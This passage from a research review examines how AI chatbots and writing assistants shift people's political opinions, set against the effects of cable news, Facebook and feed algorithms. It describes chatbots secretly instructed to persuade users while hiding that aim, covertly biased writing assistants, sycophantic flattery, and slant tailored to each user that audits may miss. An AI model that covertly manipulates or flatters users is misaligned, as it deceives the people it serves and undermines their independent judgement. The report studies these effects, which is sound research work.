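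The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in the second. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways of changing their opinions, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased them by 23.7 points.

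Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

The experiments could have missed a moderate correlation because one comparison had only 15 data points and the other only eight, especially as all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. The correlations also compare strategies, not individuals, so a person whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign than one whose opinion did not. But factual arguments did poorly and different groups of people were affected, which suggests that changing minds and prompting action are largely separate processes.

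These experiments give little support to the assumption, often made in arguments about AI and society, that a shift in opinion brings a proportional shift in behaviour. A chatbot could get many people to act while barely changing average opinion, and one that changes opinions a great deal might not get many people to act. The earlier threshold example relies on the same assumption because it applied a measured shift in attitudes to people's thresholds, so the true change in willingness to act could be much larger or smaller. A chatbot that prompted existing supporters to act first could start a cascade that opinion polls would not have predicted.

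However, signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the chatbot had asked people to do it. A slightly too agreeable assistant has no cause to promote, but it may encourage users to do what they already wanted to do, as the simulated therapist that Williams and colleagues trained did with people tempted by drugs. In that respect, flattery is more like mobilising supporters than converting opponents, so studies that measure only opinions may underestimate its effects.

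### Influence that nobody asked for

Someone who accepts half a sentence from a writing tool may not think about persuasion at all, unlike someone debating housing policy with a chatbot, who knows that their opinion is under discussion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. The other participants wrote unaided.

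People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue in their posts for the position it promoted. In a survey after the task, those with the favourable assistant were 0.22 standard deviations more positive about social media than people who wrote alone, and those with the critical assistant were 0.19 standard deviations more negative. Only 10 per cent of people whose own views matched the suggestions noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose views did not. The researchers deliberately made the bias strong and did not check whether the changes in opinion lasted.

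*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Particle.news, the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Reading the suggestions may therefore be enough to change attitudes. The researchers also warned some participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, but one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

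These experiments suggest that writers' own opinions can shift too. The earlier model of AI-edited messages left this out, and it would add to the effect on society. But the assistants in these experiments had instructions to take sides, whereas the biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in ordinary models were unplanned and often weaker, so ordinary models probably affect writers less.

Overstated certainty is another influence that users do not ask for. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and statements of opinion, read an AI's response and rate them again. Each person saw responses that varied in detail and came in three tones, from hesitant to very confident. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs,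 but were less likely to make them switch sides.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the experiment closest to an ordinary conversation. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which were not told to persuade anyone. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On American political issues, people's ratings moved by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts movement in both directions, including the random variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice, so average opinion shifted by less.

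The six models had very similar effects, with no statistically reliable differences between them. This supports the idea that the influence of AI models is correlated, even when competing companies make them.

Opinions also tended to shift in the same direction as in *deliberative polls*, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Conversations about travel did not show this pattern. Much of the models' influence may therefore have come from good reasons, which would not be manipulation. Hewitt and colleagues caution, however, that a chatbot could move people in the same direction as deliberation by quite different means.

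The conversations lacked two effects of deliberative polls, which had brought people's views closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. After talking to a chatbot, people's views were slightly more spread out than before, though the increase was not reliably larger than in the comparison group. The gap between the parties hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely to agree with a user than a room of people with opposing views is. At least in these short conversations, chatbots showed no sign of making people's opinions more alike.

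### What helps people resist

Researchers have also tested whether information given just before a conversation makes people harder to persuade. In one experiment, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against the party they supported. The table compares the results with those of two other projects.

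| What people learned beforehand | Source | Reduction in the shift | Shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected | 13.1 points out of 100 (12.6 with no label) |
| They were talking to an AI with instructions to persuade them, which they could read | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half | 6.3 points out of 100 |
| AI models can have motives to persuade and may present one side | *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* | 48% | About half of an average of 8.4 points out of 100 |
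| ChatGPT is biased against their party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% | 0.86 points on a 0–4 scale (1.20 with no message) |

The label made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. The experiment had 1,500 British participants, and at least 98 per cent of every group recognised this, with or without a label. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. On this evidence, the rule does little to protect people from persuasion.

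Showing people the chatbot's instructions helped because it revealed the chatbot's aim and its attempt to hide that aim. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that people who received the strongest message in the study wrote more and were more argumentative.

The general warning was only a few sentences long and did not mention which side the chatbot would take. Adding that information made no detectable difference. The warning also did not reliably reduce people's trust in AI overall, which suggests that they became more careful about persuasion without rejecting the technology.

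The 8.4 points may include some regression to the mean, because the chatbot usually argued against the person's starting position. If so, the warning removed more than half of the real persuasion. For example, if 2 of the 8.4 points would have occurred without persuasion, the warning's 4-point reduction would be about 63 per cent of the remaining 6.4.

Resistance can also protect false beliefs. The chatbot that DiGiuseppe and Robison used had instructions to be truthful, and it was correcting economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Of the people who received no message beforehand, 34 per cent abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who received the strongest message about bias. Politicians and company owners already accuse AI systems of political bias. Even an unfair accusation, if it became widespread, would make chatbots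 less able to mislead or inform the people who believed it.

When a model's bias is accidental, the company has no aim to disclose and may not know which way the model leans. A general warning could still help, though warnings failed with the biased writing assistants. That may be because a suggested phrase, unlike a chatbot, gives people nothing to argue with and may feel like their own idea.

The timing of a disclosure may matter as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with the help of a chatbot and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. Some of the chatbots promoted sponsored books. When the researchers later revealed this, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Some may have wanted the book, but people also find it easier to resist a choice than to reverse it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr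 warn that even a disclosure made before people choose may lose its effect once they have seen it often.

### How often, and how many times

In an experiment, researchers assign people to talk to a chatbot about politics, so the results can't show how many people would do so by choice. Suppose a persuasive conversation moves a person by 0.4 SD, and 39 per cent of the shift remains after each month. If 1 per cent of the population had such a conversation every month, always in the same direction, average opinion would never move by more than about 0.007 SD. If everyone had one every month, and each worked as well as the first, the limit would be about 0.66 SD. Estimates of the effect on society can therefore differ a hundredfold, even when they use the same experimental result, depending on how many people they assume have these conversations.

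Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be hard to get so many people to engage with a persuasive AI outside a paid survey. A biased everyday assistant doesn't face this obstacle, because people use it for other reasons. But few of their requests may touch on the subject of its bias.

The effect of repeated conversations is harder to guess. In the petition experiments, the conversations that taught people the most also changed their opinions the most. A second conversation with the same arguments would probably have less effect because people would already know the facts. Flattery and a confident tone don't depend on new facts, so they may keep working for longer, or people may get used to them. An experiment with one conversation per person can't distinguish between these possibilities.

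## Chatbots in ordinary use

Researchers have to follow people for weeks while they use a chatbot for their own purposes to learn how repeated contact affects them. Velez and colleagues did this in the summer and autumn of 2026. They built a platform much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, that ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited users by emailing almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, 3,160 people who were still active entered the main experiment.

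### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the platform. The researchers paid them to do small tasks on it, such as planning a trip, and let them import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 randomly chosen people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person. It could do so only once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty. The argument had to be "a natural continuation, not a lecture". The other 1,738 people used the same platform without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI,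 like those in survey experiments, while everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

The researchers picked UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Elected officials rarely discuss it, it has had admirers in both parties, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. AI companies might also want to promote it, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

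The eight weeks of quiet argument moved people 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot took, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. The researchers also treated one survey question as a ballot proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month. The quiet arguments shifted this hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

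### Received and accepted

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and pointed out that most experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote two or more messages.

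An assistant that people already use has a ready audience, but it can try to persuade them only when a suitable topic comes up. In the eight-week experiment, people whose chatbot had the secret instruction had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned UBI in 3.4 per cent of them. Four in ten people never saw it mention UBI. Only 44 per cent had at least one conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, partly because its arguments against UBI often began by conceding the policy's benefits. The average was 1.2 such conversations per person.

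After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered any mention of UBI, so the researchers added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60 per cent would have taken another 11 weeks without these changes.

To estimate the effect on people who heard the argument, the researchers divided 0.034 by 0.51, the increase that the instruction caused in the share of final respondents who had heard the chatbot argue its side at least once. The result is 0.068 SD, assuming the instruction had no effect on anyone else. Rarity therefore halved the effect, but people who heard the argument still moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. Velez and colleagues stress how seldom persuasive conversations arise in ordinary use, but by their own figures, rarity reduced the effect less than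 the argument's weaker influence on those who heard it.

One reason is that the arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Another is that people had time to forget them. The researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately, whereas someone in the other group might have read a sentence about UBI a month before the final survey. The effect was larger among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI in the day before that survey.

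| Who | Shift in attitudes to UBI |
|---|---|
| People who had one open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 SD |
| People reached by the quiet arguments, among those with an opening in the previous 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| All people reached by the quiet arguments | 0.068 SD |
| Everyone assigned to the quiet chatbot | 0.034 SD |

The second row is the least certain because people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, and because the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. Taken at face value, it suggests that shorter and less forceful arguments cut the effect by a factor of about 2.6, fading halved what was left, and limited reach halved it again.

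### Whether more exposure would do more

If small pushes add up, their effect should grow over the weeks and be larger in people who receive more of them. Velez and colleagues found neither pattern. In seven weekly surveys, the difference between the groups ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear rise. The researchers also replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many opportunities for persuasion would arise. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more than the other group's.

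Neither test was sensitive enough to settle the matter. Each weekly estimate had a margin of error of about 0.035 SD, as large as the whole effect at the end, so a slow rise would have been hard to detect. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the margin of error on that comparison was roughly three times as large.

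How long the shift lasted is also unknown, because the effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later. The best clue comes from a pilot on the same platform in July, in which 4,423 people were asked to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot argued that social media benefits mental health, and for the other half it gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot made people's attitudes 0.17 SD more favourable. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, after eight weeks it was 0.06, and about a week after that it was 0.03 and no longer statistically detectable.

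On those figures, between 15 and 35 per cent of a shift remains after about two months. If the shift on UBI faded at the same rate and every further eight weeks of quiet argument added another 0.034 SD, the total would settle at 0.04 to 0.05 SD, however many years the arguments continued. Without any fading, the total would reach about 0.22 SD in the first year.

One belief in the pilot was slower to recover. After eight weeks, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot still agreed less, by about 0.1 standard deviations, that scientists consider social media harmful. Beliefs about what experts think may outlast the attitudes they support, but this result comes from only one of five questions in an analysis the researchers had not preregistered.

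### The sceptical reading and its limits

These results favour the view that the danger is exaggerated. The researchers chose a topic on which minds were easy to change. In a separate test, the two models shifted views on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation. The researchers also paid people to use the platform and added features to create more opportunities for persuasion, but opinion still barely moved. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

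The secret instruction also made users think less of the platform. They rated it about 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than people with an unmodified chatbot did, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would notice sooner. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which reached people who were asking about other things but was obvious to everyone.

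The strength of this deterrent in a real market is uncertain. People in the stealth group said they were less willing to continue, but they sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the platform just as much. The researchers also paid people $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers lack.

The deterrent is weaker still against manipulation that a system learns from users' approval. The chatbot in this experiment contradicted everyone, whereas one that flatters people gives them a reason to come back. In a further test, the researchers took 437 opening messages from users to which the chatbot had replied with a mention of UBI. For each, they generated an openly persuasive reply and had a reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, score both versions. The original, quiet replies scored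 0.41 SD higher. Training on approval would therefore tend to discourage open persuasion. But the test did not include replies with no argument at all, so it can't show whether training would also remove quiet persuasion.

Velez and colleagues write that effects of this size could matter in a close election, and a shift of one percentage point would reverse some results. But their estimate for the imaginary vote is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

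To affect an election, the chatbot would also have to push everyone the same way, but here it pushed opponents and supporters of UBI in opposite directions. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards UBI and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. There were nearly twice as many supporters as opponents, so the two movements almost cancelled out, and average support rose by less than 0.01 SD. If a whole country had used this chatbot, its average opinion would hardly have changed, and the two camps would have moved very slightly closer together. If a chatbot promoted UBI to everybody, many of its conversations would be with people who already agreed, and the experiment did not estimate how far they would move.

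Manipulation could still have a large effect in several other ways. The researchers changed the chatbot's behaviour with a paragraph of instructions and did not retrain the model, although Hackenburg and colleagues had found that training can make models considerably more persuasive. If a model picked up a manipulative habit in training, the habit could appear wherever users rewarded it, not only in conversations about UBI. The study mainly measured opinion about one policy. Its surveys also found no detectable change in trust in the platform or attitudes to AI, but they did not show whether people became surer of themselves, relied more on the chatbot for decisions or consulted their friends less.

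The comparison also misses anything that participants passed on to people outside the study, as do all experiments that assign individuals separately. Eight weeks is also a short time, and people who have relied on the same assistant for years may trust it more than these participants did, or may have learned to discount its habits. Participants also knew when they enrolled that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

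### How often politics comes up

Records of ordinary chatbot use also contain little politics, so the experiment's low rate of openings may not have been peculiar to UBI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.9 per cent of them, under a broad definition that included questions about welfare benefits, court rulings and official forms as well as parties and elections.

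The share of conversations that were political varied by source. It was 3.3 per cent in a collection from free ChatGPT services whose users had agreed to let researchers keep the data, and 18.7 per cent among conversations that people had chosen to share publicly. None of the collections is a representative sample of chatbot users. Longer conversations were more likely to be political. In the ChatGPT collection, the share rose from 2.6 per cent when the user wrote one message to 12.4 per cent when they wrote eleven or more. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that extended exchanges are more persuasive than single messages, so politics may come up disproportionately often in the conversations where a chatbot has most influence.

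Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on the company's own records of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75 per cent of them, and elections or voting in 0.51 per cent. Only about one conversation in ten thousand included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, published by the newsletter Free Systems, counted only conversations whose main subject was politics, using data Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Such conversations made up about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 per cent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

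Chatbots have even fewer chances to influence users on specific issues. Abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations, or one in 2,500, on the platform that Velez and colleagues built. At about eight conversations a week, a typical user would discuss it once in six years. A model with a slant on abortion could therefore have had almost no direct influence on most of these users' views on the subject, although a few users probably raised it often.

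However, averages over a year or a population can hide short periods that matter. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood, but requests for help comparing the options or choosing were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Few voters hear much about these contests from other sources, so a chatbot's answer competes with less information, and on Election Day its effect has little time to fade before they vote.

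The number of people involved is also uncertain. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, put it at 8 per cent of American adults, while another survey, which asked a different question, found that 40 per cent had used AI for information about elections. Those who discuss politics with a chatbot may mostly be people with a strong interest in it, whose views are the hardest to change. But people also tend to ask about things they are unsure of, and they may take an answer they requested more seriously than an argument they did not ask for.

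Chatbots have fewer chances to flatter users' political views than these totals suggest, because most political conversations don't include one. Users stated their own position in only 8.2 per cent of the political conversations in Zu's ChatGPT collection, or about one in 370 of all conversations. Most of the rest were practical requests for an explanation, a draft or a summary. Public events can change how often users state a position. Just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of Americans' political conversations that included a stated position rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change among users elsewhere.

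All these figures put limits on how much a chatbot can change political opinion. They are much weaker evidence of its effects on habits or self-confidence, because a chatbot can overpraise an essay, a business plan or one side of a family quarrel on any day.

### One direction, or towards each user

Chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations, so their answers may suit a user's political views even if the user never states them. If chatbots do tailor political answers, a slant is more likely to divide people and less likely to move average opinion.

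*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test run in the last four days before the 2026 midterms with 160 ChatGPT users recruited in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same questions to ChatGPT through each person's account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, with no indication of which answers had drawn on memory.

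With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. Participants had told the researchers their party, but ChatGPT was never given this information, so the shift must have come from cues in earlier conversations. The slant was mainly in emphasis, with no substantial difference in sources or tone. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

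The 0.10 SD here is based on how much slant varies among answers, while the 0.034 SD from the eight-week experiment is based on how much attitudes vary among people, so the two can't be compared. Turning memory on made a difference of roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The audit did not test whether reading the answers changed anyone's mind, and the researchers describe their analysis as preliminary. They may have underestimated the tailoring, since chatbots can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

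Other audits had similar results. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok using AI-driven personas that hinted at their politics without stating them, and found that both chatbots adapted their answers on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety to the implied ideology. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 16 million answers about the 2024 election and found that models' answers shifted, to varying degrees, when users said something like "I am a Democrat".

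These findings don't rule out a slant common to all users' answers. The Princeton researchers compared answers to the same person with memory on and off, so their comparison can't detect a slant present in both. Six models had similar effects in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely shared biases in AI editing, which suggests that a common slant exists on at least some topics. A common slant can also occur alongside one tailored to the user. If every answer leaned 0.05 SD towards the Democrats and memory added 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, Democrats would get answers 0.15 SD to the left and Republicans would get answers 0.05 SD to the right. Both groups would find the chatbot agreeable, but with equal numbers of each, the average answer would still lean 0.05 SD to the left.

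Tailoring also makes a slant harder to detect. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes. That works when an instruction affects the answers everyone gets. But most audits query the model directly, without any user's history, and would miss a slant that appears only when the chatbot has information about the user.

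## What television, advertising and social media feeds did

Eight weeks is too short to show what years of contact with a slightly slanted source would do. Television channels, political campaigns and social media feeds have had much longer, and researchers have measured what some of them did to votes and opinions. The measured effects range from undetectable to enough votes to decide a presidential election.

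### A slanted channel arrives town by town

Fox News, a conservative 24-hour news channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. Local cable companies had limited channel space and signed agreements with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often got it years apart. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used these differences in timing to compare 9,256 American towns, about a fifth of which had Fox on cable by November 2000. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox than in the others. The two groups had shown no such difference in elections before Fox existed, so the channel probably didn't just go to places already turning Republican.

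A shift of roughly 0.01 standard deviations in a whole town's opinion would produce a change of that size, but only some residents watched the channel. In a national survey, about 17 per cent of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, and far fewer watched for a full half hour. Fox persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if the audience includes everyone who watched in the past week, or 11 to 28 per cent if it includes only those who watched for a full half hour. Some of those it persuaded would otherwise not have voted at all.

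DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes to Republicans nationwide in 2000. George W. Bush won Florida that year, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox hardly covered, which suggests that viewers' general outlook had changed. The effect had not shrunk by 2004, although viewers had had plenty of time to notice the slant.

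Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40 per cent of the towns thought to lack Fox in 2000 did have it. With better data, the estimate of 0.4 to 0.7 points fell to between 0.26 and 0.36. They also used differences in Fox's channel number to measure its effect after it had reached almost everyone. Channels with low numbers attract more viewers, and Fox's number varied from place to place for reasons that had little to do with local politics. A typical difference in its number led people to watch about 2.5 minutes more a week, which raised the Republican vote among those people by 0.3 points.

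Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels they agree with and the channels gradually change their views. In this model, removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican presidential vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. Over those years, the channel's audience roughly doubled and its slant moved further right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than the researchers had expected.

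If the 2008 figure is right, a slanted source can become a major political force within about a decade. But nobody observed that effect directly. The researchers measured the effect of watching Fox for 2.5 minutes a week, while the average person in their model watched for about an hour, 24 times as long, so the figure depends heavily on how well the model extrapolates. The smaller estimate for 2000 is much more reliable because two different methods roughly agree on it.

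### One message, passed on by friends

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote. The message included an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond, Fariss and colleagues then checked the public voting records of 6.3 million users.

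People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The version without faces had no detectable effect. Each close friend who received the message also made a user about 0.22 points more likely to vote. A close friend was someone the user interacted with unusually often on the site, and the average user had about ten. Messages to other Facebook friends made no difference to whether the user voted. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends, which together equalled 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population.

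The estimate for friends is much less certain than the direct one. If friends had no influence at all, chance would usually have produced a figure between −0.18 and 0.17 points, and 0.22 is only just outside that range. The estimate also implies that a message to one close friend raised a person's turnout by more than half as much as a message to that person. *Social networks and voter turnout* cites a doorstep canvassing experiment in which a similar share of the effect, 60 per cent, passed from one voter to another in the same household. It would be surprising if each of ten Facebook friends had almost as much influence as a housemate.

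Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found smaller effects. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports a direct effect of 0.24 points and a further 0.10 for each close friend. They estimate that this added 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends, or about two votes among friends for each direct vote, compared with nearly five in 2010.

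Even the lower figure is good evidence that people can pass on a small influence and amplify it. The results don't support the broader claim that James Fowler, who worked on both experiments, made in National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, that "the network multiplies whatever it is seeded with". Most people approve of voting, hardly anyone campaigns against it, and Facebook had shown users which of their friends were doing it. An opinion someone gets privately from a chatbot has none of these advantages unless they tell other people about it.

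### Advertisements and visits from campaigners

Election campaigns repeat their messages far more often than Facebook did, but with less effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned some people to watch campaign advertisements and others to watch one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and the effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

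The researchers measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. They point out that the total could be large if each further advertisement worked nearly as well as the last. But the effect of one advertisement can't simply be multiplied by the number shown. Voters in the experiment cited by Simon and Altay saw 754 advertisements on average, which at 0.05 points each would have moved them almost 38 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They barely moved, so the effects must have faded or worn out almost completely.

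*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) also reports nine original field experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. Their average effect on candidate choice was again zero. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that online advertisements with more than 1.1 million views had only a small effect on the Democratic vote in the areas that received them.

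Campaigns can win more votes when they target people who are open to persuasion. *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017), a summary by Kalla and Broockman, describes how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to find such groups of voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets from polls and intuition. The average effect can therefore be zero even when a minority is affected, and the same could be true of a chatbot that manipulates only some of its users.

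Several differences may explain why Fox changed votes when campaigns mostly didn't. Its viewers watched week after week for years, and they had chosen to watch the news rather than sit through an advertisement. The comparison between towns also includes any influence viewers had on their neighbours, which an experiment on separate individuals would miss.

### Turning a feed off and turning it on

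A *feed algorithm* selects and orders the posts that each user of a social network sees. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead, with the newest posts first. This changed the political content they saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

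Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Three quarters had been using the algorithm beforehand. Turning it off had no detectable effect on their political views, as in the Meta experiment. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 per cent of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed.

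The algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and would still have seen those accounts if they had returned to the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off therefore left much of its influence in place. This could also explain the Meta result, and it would fit an earlier experiment in which people became less polarised after leaving Facebook completely.

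The platforms and the questions also differed. X's algorithm favoured one side, and its effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Neither experiment changed how strongly people identified with a party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities take longer to shift than opinions on current issues. The positive result also comes from only about 1,200 people, who had deliberately avoided the default feed and may have been unusual in other ways.

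In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), one of the researchers said that these effects appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. The experiment's averages give little sign that longer use has a much larger effect. People who had used the algorithm all along were no more likely than the newcomers to call the Trump investigations unacceptable (23.4 per cent compared with 25.2), and the two groups were almost equally hostile to Ukraine's president. The shift may have reached its limit within weeks. However, people had chosen their original feeds, so the long-term users might have been more liberal to begin with.

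Gauthier and colleagues did not estimate the effect on average opinion nationwide. If one American adult in five used the algorithmic feed and each moved by 0.12 SD, average opinion would move by 0.024 SD. The actual shift would probably be smaller, because many people use X only occasionally.

The comparison between the two switches suggests that experiments in which people stop using a chatbot may miss its past influence. Someone who gives up a chatbot for a month may keep the opinions, habits and sources it introduced them to. If researchers then found no difference between that person and people who kept using it, they might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had never had any effect.

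### Whether opposing influences cancel

People who doubt that small influences add up often argue that something will counteract them. In an election, for example, if two candidates buy the same amount of equally good advertising, neither gains anything, although either would suffer by stopping. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* notes that no candidate will stop advertising just to find out whether it works. However, cancelling doesn't explain why Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero. The people whom campaigners contacted and the people they left alone both heard from the other side, so a contact that worked should still have produced a difference between them.

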